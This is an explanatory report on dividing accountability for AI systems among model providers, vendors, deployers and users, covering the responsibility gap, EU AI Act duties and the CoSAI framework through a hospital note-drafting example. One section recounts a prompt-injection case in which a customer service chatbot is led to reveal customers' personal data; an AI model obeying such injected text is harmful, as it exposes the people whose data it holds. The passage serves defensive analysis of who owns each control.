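# Shared accountability for AI systems: assigning duties, keeping records and making human review work

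## Why responsibility for an AI system is hard to place

A shared accountability framework divides responsibility for an AI system among the organisations and people who build, supply, deploy, use and oversee it. Such frameworks are needed because a hospital, bank or welfare office often buys an application from one firm that runs on another firm's model, and its own staff then act on the output. When something goes wrong, several parties have contributed, each knows only part of what happened, and the person who took the last step may understand the system least. These frameworks rely on documents passed on with the system, records that investigators can use to reconstruct events, and people who review or can stop what the system does.

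A hypothetical hospital group buys an assistant to draft visit notes and follow-up plans for its primary care clinicians. The vendor built the assistant by adapting another company's large language model with de-identified visit notes. The group's clinical leaders read evaluation reports, approve a limited rollout and require in writing that clinicians review and edit every draft. Use then spreads beyond the first clinics. Some months later, the patient safety office finds a cluster of patients whose abnormal blood tests or scans nobody followed up. In many of these cases, the clinician had used the assistant to draft the note. The case is adapted from a scenario in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which leaves the cause open. The assistant may have omitted recommendations or applied a template too broadly, or clinicians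 may have relied too heavily on its default plans.

### What accountability consists of

Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European government, proposes this narrow definition and describes the word as having become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". The definition requires an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum with the right to question the actor, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a professional tribunal. The actor informs the forum, which asks questions and passes judgement. Consequences, which range from fines to a ruined reputation, need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

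Judgement also requires a standard. Bovens does not list one among his elements, but he observes that forums apply different criteria and so reach different verdicts on the same conduct. In the hospital case, a medical tribunal would ask whether the clinician met professional norms, while a data protection authority would look at the visit notes used in training.

Responsibility is broader than accountability. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, distinguish causal responsibility (having contributed to an outcome), moral responsibility (being a fair target for praise or blame) and role responsibility (the duties of a position). A clinician has a role responsibility to follow up an abnormal result even if nobody ever asks about it, whereas accountability requires somebody who may ask. A person can also be accountable without being to blame. Giubilini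 (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the family an explanation, on one account because he helped to cause an outcome that he had a duty to guard against.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. If the hospital's insurer pays an injured patient and nobody explains what happened, the hospital has met its liability without giving an account. Accountability can also exist without liability. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot impose formal sanctions but often secure redress.

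If the vendor posts its error rates on a website, it is being transparent, but readers have no right to an answer from it. Bovens treats this kind of transparency as a precondition for accountability but not accountability itself, since it does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by any particular forum.

### Who acts over the lifecycle

The lifecycle of an AI system runs from data collection and training through deployment and monitoring to retirement. The main parties, with their counterparts in the hospital case, are these:

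| Stage | Who acts | What they decide | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data supplier | Which data to gather, and with what permissions | Sources of the model's training text; clinics whose notes the vendor used |
| Model training | Model provider | Design, training, tests before release, terms of use | The company behind the language model |
| Application building | Application developer | Adaptation, prompts, safeguards, evaluation | The vendor |
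| Integration | Platform | Where the system runs and what it connects to | The supplier of the electronic health record |
| Deployment and monitoring | Deployer | Whether to adopt it, for which users, under which rules, and when to withdraw it | The hospital group |
| Use | Individual user | Whether to accept, edit or reject an output | The clinician |
| Checking | Auditor | Whether the evidence supports what the other parties claim | The group's own auditors or an outside firm |
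| Oversight | Regulator | Which rules apply and when to penalise a breach | Health, data protection and AI authorities |

In EU law, the "provider" of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Here that would be the vendor, while the company that trained the underlying model is the model provider.

An organization's role can also change. A deployer that fine-tunes a model, meaning that it trains the model further on its own data, becomes a developer of the result, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration points out in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). The agency found good reasons to hold both developers and deployers accountable. Developers make the early decisions and know things about the model that nobody else does, while the actual effects depend on the setting, which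 deployers choose. The agency therefore wanted developers to tell deployers what uses they intended, and deployers to report back the effects they observed. It left others to work out how to divide the responsibility.

Organisations that use AI often don't learn of risks that their suppliers introduced, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also arise only when components from different suppliers are combined. For example, a model that summarises well and a note template with a very short follow-up field could each pass their own tests but leave out the most important line when used together.

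*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) mapped the chain from data collection to the clinic and found that each organisation answers to its own governing bodies, but no single body oversees the whole chain. Some contributors also fall outside the legal categories. AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as calling other software, depend on tools from outside firms. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the makers of those tools often count as neither model providers nor system providers under the EU's AI Act.

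### Many hands

This difficulty arose in public administration long before AI. Bovens describes how many officials handle a single policy, and how the people who shaped a rule have often left before anyone notices that it works badly, so that an organisation's conduct becomes a product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, revisits it for machine learning.

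The problem of many hands arises at several levels. Inside a software company, no one person makes all the development decisions, and separate teams write separate modules. The finished program depends on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. The most visible cause of a mishap is therefore often far removed from the decisive choice.

Machine learning adds more people and decisions to the chain of responsibility. One group defines the task and picks the data, and another chooses a type of model. Developers then train many candidates and keep the one that scores best on a measure they selected. These steps can amplify a skew in the data. Many applications also start from a pre-trained model, which is itself the work of many people. If that model does harm in a specific use, its maker may have described the intended uses too vaguely, or the buyer may have failed to check that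 the model suited the purpose, or both.

The fault is also harder to identify. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with a tested accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe any single misdiagnosis as one of the errors they expected, and can blame a real drop in performance on a "bug".

In the hospital case, suppose the vendor scored drafts for overall accuracy, which hides rare omissions. Suppose also that the hospital group tested the assistant on routine visits, and that clinicians read more quickly once the drafts had proved good. None of these choices alone would have harmed a patient.

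People can still be responsible for a harm when it is hard to say who is responsible for what. Lauwaert and Oimann draw a comparison with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design had weaknesses. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to establish what each was responsible for and to what extent. Cooper and colleagues take a similar view of harms that come through pre-trained models, and regard tracing them as a technical challenge that engineers can address. The case for keeping records depends on such tracing being possible.

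Bovens lists four strategies a forum can use when many hands inside one organisation contributed to an outcome. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, call the person at the top to account, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. He thinks the last is the fairest, and has moral objections to punishing any member for everything. These strategies apply to a single organisation, whereas a supply chain has no top official to summon, and a forum that wants to pursue "the organisation" must still decide which one.

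### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers hold that with AI, unlike on the ferry, there may be nobody at fault. Their argument starts from two conditions that many accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have control over the action and must sufficiently understand it and its likely consequences. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) traces these conditions back to Aristotle. Lack of control excuses a person unless it comes from recklessness, and ignorance excuses them unless it comes from negligence.

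Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can end up under no one's control. He reasoned that an ordinary machine's operating manual specifies how it will behave. An operator who follows the manual takes on control and therefore responsibility, while the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification. A machine that changes its own rules during use has no fixed specification, so neither party can predict what it will do. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. That choice was defensible, so a healthy patient who receives a cancer diagnosis has no one to blame. A pathologist can't check the result, because the program is meant for places without one. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines,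 which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Lauwaert and Oimann deny that loss of control creates a responsibility gap. A driver who knows he has epilepsy and injures a cyclist during a seizure has no control of the wheel at that moment, but most people would still hold him responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, someone who deploys an autonomous system knowing the kinds of accident it can cause is responsible for those accidents, even if nobody could have predicted the particular one. They concede that a gap may remain where the consequences were truly unforeseeable, but add that it need not matter much, since an engineer can repair a fault even if nobody deserves punishment for it. This seems less convincing as a point about accountability, because repair depends on somebody having the duty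 to find out what happened.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage" because an AI system can bear no responsibility, so designers, deployers and operators cannot transfer any to it. That leaves only humans to hold responsible, but the argument does not show that any one of them had the control and knowledge that fairness demands.

The hospital case contains both situations. A missing follow-up line is a foreseeable kind of error, and the leaders who approved the assistant are in roughly the same position as the epileptic driver. The assistant's rules also change when the vendor or the hospital installs a new version or edits a prompt, so there are human decisions to trace, which weakens the comparison with Matthias's self-altering machines. The clinician, by contrast, may have had no say in the purchase, and she cannot see how the assistant arrived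 at a draft or change how it works, although she does control the note she signs.

Habli and colleagues describe a doctor's dilemma in using an experimental system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. She can either work out the right treatment independently, in which case the tool adds little, or accept its advice blindly and lose still more control and understanding. They conclude that no one in their example robustly meets the traditional conditions for moral accountability, and that assessments of it must include developers and safety engineers.

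In the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, thirteen papers agreed that responsibility should stay with the clinician, in line with a wider tendency to blame the nearest human. Two noted that influence over decisions had spread to vendors, developers and the people who design workflows. Bagave and colleagues instead propose joint accountability, in which each organisation answers for its own product and process, while clinicians and the AI team answer together for the treatment decision. They have not tested the idea in practice. Unless the joint duty is divided further, it would also recreate the problem of many hands on a smaller scale.

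### What documents, records and human review contribute

Documents address the lack of knowledge. Like Matthias's operating manual for a simpler machine, they tell the deployer what the AI system is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. The hospital group can then fairly be held responsible for use outside the stated limits, and the vendor for failures within them. But as Ojewale and colleagues note, documents describe a system only at one point in time. The evaluation reports read by the clinical leaders may describe a version that the vendor replaced before the first missed follow-up.

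Records are the remedy for the problem of many hands because they provide traceability, the ability to reconstruct which version, data, settings and decisions produced an outcome, and who authorised them. The strongest form is an audit trail, a time-ordered record of technical events and human approvals in which later changes to the record can be detected. The hospital group's trail would show which version and prompt template were running at each affected visit, and who approved the wider rollout. If the group also logged edits, investigators could see how often clinicians accepted drafts almost unchanged. Ojewale and colleagues caution that a trail establishes the order of events but does not prove that one caused another. The safety office would therefore still have to read the charts.

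Human review is meant to restore control by having a person check an output or action, with the power to change or stop it. "Human in the loop" means that this happens before the output takes effect. Review gives the deployer somebody who can answer for each decision, but it protects patients only if that person has the time and information to judge, and resists automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. The hospital group's rule that clinicians edit every draft gives them the authority to add a missing follow-up, but not the time to reread the chart or any sign that something is missing.

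## Finding the duties that the law already fixes

Before the hospital group and its vendor negotiate who will do what, each needs a list of the duties the law already assigns it. A contract can settle who does the work and who pays if something goes wrong, but it generally cannot release a company from a duty it owes to a regulator. If the law makes the vendor responsible for testing the assistant before sale, the vendor remains responsible even if the hospital group has agreed to run the tests.

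The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is a good worked example because it assigns duties to each party separately. It also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation 2026/1744, amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Earlier summaries give the wrong dates and outdated supply chain rules. The article numbers below follow *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

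### Deciding whether the system is high-risk

Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is by being put to a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The second is through product safety law, which covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale.

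Both routes to high-risk status have exceptions. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document that judgement before sale and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists users or makes a service more convenient, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

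Whether the hospital's assistant is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A tool sold only to write up what was said during a visit may fall outside the high-risk rules. If the vendor advertises that the tool's drafts recommend follow-up tests, medical device law is more likely to apply, and the high-risk rules may then apply too. The hospital group should therefore read the sales material as well as the contract. The discussion below assumes that the assistant is high-risk.

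### What each party owes

| Matter | Provider | Deployer | Supplier of a component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, control data quality, reach suitable accuracy and security, run a quality management system, complete the conformity assessment | For most listed uses, assess the effect on fundamental rights (public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers) | Agree in writing with the provider what information, access and help to supply |
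| Documents | Write the technical documentation and instructions for use | Follow the instructions | As agreed |
| Human review | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign competent, trained people who have authority and support | As agreed |
| Input data | Specify the input needed, where appropriate | Ensure that input under its control is relevant and representative | As agreed |
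| Logs | Build in automatic logging; keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls | As agreed |
| Faults | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act | Monitor the system; suspend use and report if it may endanger health, safety or rights | As agreed |
| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities | Tell the provider at once, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | As agreed |
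| People affected | Meet accessibility rules | Tell staff before using the system at work; tell people when a system with a listed use helps to decide about them | None |

A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. Importers and distributors have lighter duties. They check that the provider has completed its paperwork, and must hold back any system they have reason to think breaches the Act.

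The provider has most of the duties, and many of the deployer's duties depend on how well the provider has met its own. The hospital group must follow the vendor's instructions, use them to monitor the assistant and, where it has to assess the effect on fundamental rights, draw on the risks that the vendor disclosed. If the vendor doesn't disclose in the instructions that drafts sometimes omit follow-up tests, the group could comply in full and still miss the problem.

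The deployer's duties fall on the organisation, and the law treats the clinician only as someone the organisation must equip. Article 26 requires the deployer to give the people who oversee the system "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define support, but the term can naturally be read to include time to check a draft. On that reading, the hospital group's editing rule falls short because it came with no extra time.

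Article 17 also requires providers to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for each part of the quality management system. Under the Act, deployers have no matching duty and are free to organise their own staff, so the hospital group does not have to name the person who approves a wider rollout or decides to switch the assistant off.

Article 4 also places a duty on every provider and deployer, whether or not the system is high-risk. It used to require them to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Since the amendment, they need only take measures to support the development of that literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. A deployer could therefore meet Article 4 with a training course that leaves some reviewers unable to spot an error, although Article 26 would still require competent people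 to oversee a high-risk system.

### How a deployer or reseller becomes a provider

These roles can change. Under Article 25, anyone, including a distributor, importer or deployer, takes on all the provider's duties for a high-risk system if they rebrand it, substantially modify it, or give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

Rebranding is the simplest case. If the hospital group puts its own name on the assistant and licenses it to neighbouring clinics, it becomes the provider. The Act applies this rule "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated", so a reseller can agree with the original vendor that the vendor will keep the provider's duties. It is unclear from the wording whether a regulator must accept that agreement or whether it binds only the two companies, so a careful reseller would make sure that the vendor is carrying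 out those duties. The Act makes no such allowance for contracts under the other two routes.

A substantial modification is a change to a system after it goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act or alter the purpose it was assessed for. Suppose the hospital group fine-tunes the assistant on its own notes. The group remains a deployer if the vendor planned for local tuning and assessed its effects, but it has probably become a provider if the vendor did not and the tuned version omits follow-up tests more often. This test is narrower than the US telecommunications agency's view, under which any fine-tuning would be enough.

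The group may not know whether its change meets the definition until it has tested the tuned version. The instructions for use must list any changes that the provider determined in advance, so a planned change that is missing from the list may meet the definition. The definition is not limited to retraining, and an edited prompt template could also qualify if it had the same effect.

Changing a system's purpose requires no technical work. For example, an employer might buy a general-purpose chatbot to draft letters and then set it up to rank job applicants. The chatbot was not high-risk, but recruitment is listed as a high-risk use, so the employer most likely becomes the provider of a high-risk system as well as its deployer. It must then have a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software whose workings it has never seen. A single manager trying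 to save time could cause this, which is a good reason to keep a register of uses as well as purchases.

Manufacturers can also become providers without changing anything. If a company sells a regulated product under its own name with a high-risk AI safety component inside, the company counts as the provider of that component, whoever built it.

### What suppliers must hand over since the 2026 amendment

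When somebody else becomes the provider, the original provider loses that status for the system in question. If its duties simply ended there, the employer in the example would hold every obligation and none of the knowledge. Article 25 therefore obliges the original provider to cooperate, and the amendment spells out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation good enough to assess whether the system meets the provider's obligations
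- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

A supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The employer whose chatbot came with such a term would take on the provider's duties with no right to help in meeting them. The exemption seems to fit only systems that were not already high-risk, so a vendor of high-risk software probably could not use it against a customer who modifies the software. Even where the duty to cooperate applies, it is subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information, and the parties could dispute how much documentation is "sufficient".

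A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies AI systems, tools, services, components or processes used in it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The amendment added AI models to the list of supplied items, so the hospital's vendor now clearly needs such an agreement with the company that supplies the language model. The rule may also cover firms that supply tools for AI agents, if those tools are used in a high-risk system. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. Another chapter of the Act gives providers of general-purpose models further duties, including a duty to inform the companies that build on their models.

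The amendment also introduced fines for breaking either rule. A company that refuses to cooperate or has no written agreement now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, the same maximum as for breaching the main duties of providers or deployers.

These changes address some of the reasons organisations fail to learn of risks from their suppliers. A supplier that knows of a weakness and would rather keep quiet now has a legal reason to disclose it. A supplier cannot disclose a weakness it has not noticed, however. Access for testing is more useful in that case, and also when a fault appears only once parts are combined, because the new provider can test the parts together. The written agreement is probably the weaker of the two instruments, because the parties must specify what help is needed but a small vendor still has to negotiate the details with a much larger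 model company.

### When the duties begin

The provider and deployer duties in the table, and Article 25, will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed use and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. The ban on certain practices and the literacy duty have applied since February 2025, and the chapter on general-purpose models since August 2025. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations against treating the amendment as a broad pause.

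The list of duties may still change for products such as medical devices. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people as well as the AI Act does, and it can then limit the corresponding parts of the Act, including Article 25. The amendment has already moved machinery out of most of the Act and into its own product law. If the hospital's assistant is a medical device, its vendor can draw up only a provisional list for now.

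The high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that once a provider has lawfully sold a single unit, it can go on selling the same type and model under the old rules as long as the design stays the same. The exemption also covers deployers, so a private hospital using such a system would have no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

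The exemption gives vendors a reason to release a product early and then avoid redesigning it. How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change, since vendors update most AI software often. A hospital group buying in 2027 should ask the vendor in writing whether it considers the product exempt, and until when.

National authorities enforce these duties for most systems. The amendment gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole charge of many systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, though not of AI related to regulated products. The Office has authority over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. If an employer rejects an applicant using a hiring tool from a company that also trained the underlying model, the company would answer to the AI Office and the employer to a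 national authority.

### The missing standards and the argument over delay

The Act states many requirements in general terms, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy". Companies usually rely on harmonised standards to turn such phrases into something they can build and test. European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission cites those it approves in the EU's Official Journal. As the European Ombudsman explains, a manufacturer that relies on a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so authorities treat it as complying with the corresponding law.

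The standards for high-risk AI are late. The Commission requested them from two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026, one standard had been cited in the Official Journal, EN 18286 on quality management systems for providers, and the rest were still in development.

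CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July, but its legal effect dates from 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard can help the hospital's vendor organise its procedures and assign responsibilities among its staff, but it does not set a benchmark for how accurate a draft must be or how a clinician should be able to oversee it. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more open.

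These gaps are the main argument for delay. When it proposed the amendment, the European Commission (2025) reported that member states were late in designating authorities and assessment bodies, and that companies lacked standards, guidance and compliance tools. It expected these problems to raise costs significantly. A vendor that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, and might have had to redo the work when the standards arrived. Accountability is another argument for delay, because without a designated authority, a company has duties but no forum to question it about them.

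The amendment postponed the deadlines but left the core requirements for high-risk systems almost unchanged. Most of the relief goes to smaller companies, which can use a simplified form for technical documentation and, in many cases, a simplified quality management system. Large vendors mainly get more time, along with new exposure to fines under Article 25. Parliament and Council asked the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time but did not provide for moving the dates if it is late again, so vendors could face the same problem in December 2027.

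The delay also disadvantages the people affected by these systems. Until that month, an employer that uses AI to screen applicants has no duty under Article 26 to tell them it does. The delay seems defensible for requirements that depend on technical standards, such as accuracy. But the amendment also postponed duties that need no standard, which is harder to justify. These include informing applicants and assigning a trained person to oversee the system.

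### Where Colorado, California and South Korea put the burden

The employer that ranks job applicants with AI would meet a different division of duties elsewhere.

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 came closest to the EU model, with separate duties for developers and deployers of systems that help make "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. In the 2024 text, both must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The developer must give the deployer the information it needs to assess the system and report any discrimination it discovers. An employer that deploys such a system must run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year, notify applicants, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Much of the continuing work therefore falls on the deployer, whereas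 the EU puts most of its requirements on the provider before sale. The legislature has since reopened the act, first postponing it from February to June 2026, so an employer should check these duties against the text now in force.

California regulates automated decisions through its privacy law, which places the main duties on the business that uses the technology. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. An employer must notify applicants before using the technology, explain on request how it was used and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A business that supplies the technology to others has a narrower duty to give them the facts they need for their own risk assessments.

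The Californian rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person who knows how to interpret the output considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Employers therefore have a strong incentive to claim that such human review takes place.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places its main duties on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built with it. For "high-impact" uses, which include hiring, lending and healthcare, these businesses must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep documents showing they have done so. The act treats those who receive an AI product or service as users, so an employer that only buys a screening tool may have few duties. The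 maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

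## Assigning an owner to every remaining duty

The law leaves many duties without a named owner, such as reading the hospital group's monitoring reports or switching off its assistant. Unless somebody assigns them in advance, these duties fall to whoever happens to notice a problem.

To assign the remaining duties, an organisation breaks the system into components, names one party accountable for each, and records who supports that party. It then defines what each party must pass to the next and when. Finally, it writes these arrangements into supplier contracts and staff job descriptions.

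The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), is a detailed guide to this procedure. CoSAI is a project of the standards body OASIS, and its governing board approved the framework in May 2026. The framework deals mainly with security, but a hospital can use the same method for missed blood tests.

### Five layers and eight roles

CoSAI sorts the components of an AI system into five layers and describes eight roles that organisations or people can play in them. An "agent platform provider", for example, supplies the software in which AI agents plan their work and use tools.

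| Layer | What it covers | Roles | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policies, sector rules, training of users | System governance; system users | The group's leaders and compliance staff; clinicians |
| Information | Data the system uses, and who may see it | Data provider | The group's own records; the clinics whose notes the vendor used |
| Application | Prompts, safeguards, links to other software | Application developer; agent platform provider | The vendor |
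| Platform | Computing power and the software that runs the model | Platform provider; model serving; agent platform provider | The health record supplier and whoever hosts the model |
| Model | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider | The model company |

CoSAI starts from layers because job titles vary between organisations, while an application always depends on a platform and a model. Requirements pass down the layers. If a health regulator expects the hospital group to validate each change to the model, both the vendor and the model company have to announce changes.

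Within each layer, CoSAI separates the party "accountable" for a component from those "responsible" for doing the work or only supporting it. For user training, the deploying organisation is accountable and the application developer is responsible. The hospital group can therefore let the vendor run the course, but it must answer for the result if clinicians finish unable to spot an omission.

CoSAI's suggested assignments need checking before anyone copies them. For fine-tuning, CoSAI makes the model provider accountable and the application developer responsible, so a model company would answer for changes it may never see. In the EU, a company that fine-tunes a high-risk system may also become its provider by law. An organisation should fill in the statutory duties first and use CoSAI's defaults only for the remaining duties.

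### The chatbot that leaked personal data

CoSAI illustrates its method with a customer service chatbot connected to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection, which means feeding a model text that makes it disregard its instructions, and the chatbot reveals customers' personal data. CoSAI describes the argument that usually follows. The model provider blames the configuration, the cloud company points to its customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model. Under the framework, each party answers for its own controls:

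- the model provider for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses
- the platform provider for keeping customers' systems isolated, which limits how far a breach can spread
- the application developer for checking inputs and for access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data
- the deploying organisation for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and having a plan for incidents

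When each component has one accountable party, investigators can ask which controls failed and who must repair each one. Several controls may have failed together, so more than one party may be at fault for an incident.

This division is weakest between the developer and the deploying organisation. The organisation decides which data the chatbot may reach, and the developer builds the restriction. Suppose the organisation never classified its old customer addresses and the developer connected the whole database by default. Each could fairly blame the other. A defined hand-off would prevent this. The organisation would give the developer a signed list of permitted fields, and the developer would block everything else and send back a test result. If an address leaked, the list would show whether the organisation had permitted it or the developer had failed to block it.

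The model provider's duty is also vague. If every available model is vulnerable to some degree, a provider accountable for its model's susceptibility can't guarantee that the model will resist every attack. The parties would have to agree on something they can check, such as a minimum score on a test of resistance to attacks or a deadline for disclosing newly discovered attacks.

### Who runs the system

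The right owner for a component depends on whether the customer buys a finished service or runs the system itself. CoSAI's clearest example is prompts. If a customer buys a finished application hosted by the supplier, the application developer answers for the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and the documents the application retrieves, while the customer answers for what its users type. If the customer builds its own application on a hosted platform, it takes over the system prompt and shares accountability for the retrieved documents. The agent provider then answers for the prompts that make an agent plan and call tools. On rented servers, the customer answers for all of these. In all three cases, the model provider answers for the safety instructions built into the model.

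The hospital group bought a finished service, so the vendor is responsible for the note template. If the group's IT staff later get permission to edit the template, the group should take over that duty, and the owner listed in a table drawn up at purchase will be wrong from then on. Such changes are easy to miss because nobody signs a new contract.

CoSAI's broader matrix of layers is less helpful because, for a hosted application, it marks the customer's part as "shared" in four of the five layers. CoSAI defines "shared" as both sides having distinct, complementary obligations, so an organisation still has to split each of those entries to give every duty one accountable party.

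### What happens to the rule when agents act alone

CoSAI also moves accountability according to how independently an AI agent works, on a scale adapted from the one used for self-driving cars.

| Level | What people do | Example | Who mainly answers for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Carry out the whole task | Search | User or deploying organisation |
| 1: human-initiated | Start each action | Code completion | User or deploying organisation |
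| 2: human-approved | Approve plans before the agent acts | Document drafting | Application developer |
| 3: human-supervised | Watch the agent work | Automated testing | Application developer |
| 4: human-on-loop | Handle exceptions | Scheduled reports | Application developer and agent provider |
| 5: full autonomy | Review afterwards | Research agents | Application developer and agent provider |

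The hospital's assistant drafts documents for approval, which puts it at level 2. CoSAI would therefore hold the vendor accountable for how the assistant behaves and for giving clinicians a workable approval step, even though a clinician approves every draft and would usually be the one blamed.

At levels 4 and 5, the agent provider takes on "shared accountability" with the application developer, while the deploying organisation answers for the limits on the agent and the means of stopping it. This seems to contradict CoSAI's principle of "exactly one accountable party per component". The conflict also extends beyond autonomous agents, because CoSAI's list of the evidence each party should hold names two accountable parties for the information, application and platform layers.

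The contradiction often disappears once somebody divides the component further. For instance, the agent provider supplies a permission system, and the developer chooses which permissions to grant. If an agent deletes files it should only have read, a log of the settings will usually show whether the developer gave it permission to delete them or the permission system failed.

Other failures come from how the parts of a system interact. Suppose the hospital group later allows its assistant to order repeat blood tests on its own. The agent provider's software resends any request that gets no reply, and the vendor has instructed the agent to keep trying until the laboratory confirms. One afternoon the laboratory is slow to reply, and a patient ends up with six orders for the same test. Both parts worked as their makers specified, and splitting the system into smaller parts would not identify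 an owner for the failure.

The rule can still work in such cases if the parties treat the assembled system as a separate component and give it an owner. The natural owner is whoever selected the parts and can test them together, usually the application developer. This is a heavy burden for a small developer, which would be answerable for software it cannot fully inspect, so it would need access for testing and a right to recover costs from the agent provider. But if two companies are jointly responsible for the combination, the rule fails at the levels where people see least of what the agent does.

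For some protection, CoSAI advises organisations to obtain contractual commitments from agent providers at level 5, and to record the level of any agent at level 3 or above and review it every quarter. The review matters because one change to an agent's settings, such as removing an approval step, can raise its level and so change who is accountable for it.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It keeps humans ultimately accountable for what agents do and recommends that organisations allocate duties to their own teams and to outside parties such as model developers and agent providers. A hospital group could follow both, using Singapore's approach to divide work among its managers and CoSAI's layers to check that no supplier is missing.

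### Dividing accountability or holding it jointly

Some researchers, including Bagave and colleagues, doubt that accountability can be divided this finely. Their joint model makes clinicians and the AI team accountable together for treatment decisions. They argue that an AI recommendation changes the decision even when a clinician is free to reject it, because using it well takes training, thought and time. If the clinician alone answers for the result, the other parties can make her a scapegoat. They add that patients experience all the organisations involved as a single healthcare system.

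The proposal partly fits the hospital case, because clinicians and developers who expect to explain a missed follow-up together have a reason to talk before it happens. Bagave and colleagues see explanations of a model's output as a way to start that conversation. But they acknowledge that how much the parties can share depends on how critical the decision is and how autonomous the system is. They also leave open how to put joint accountability into practice, so the problem of many hands remains.

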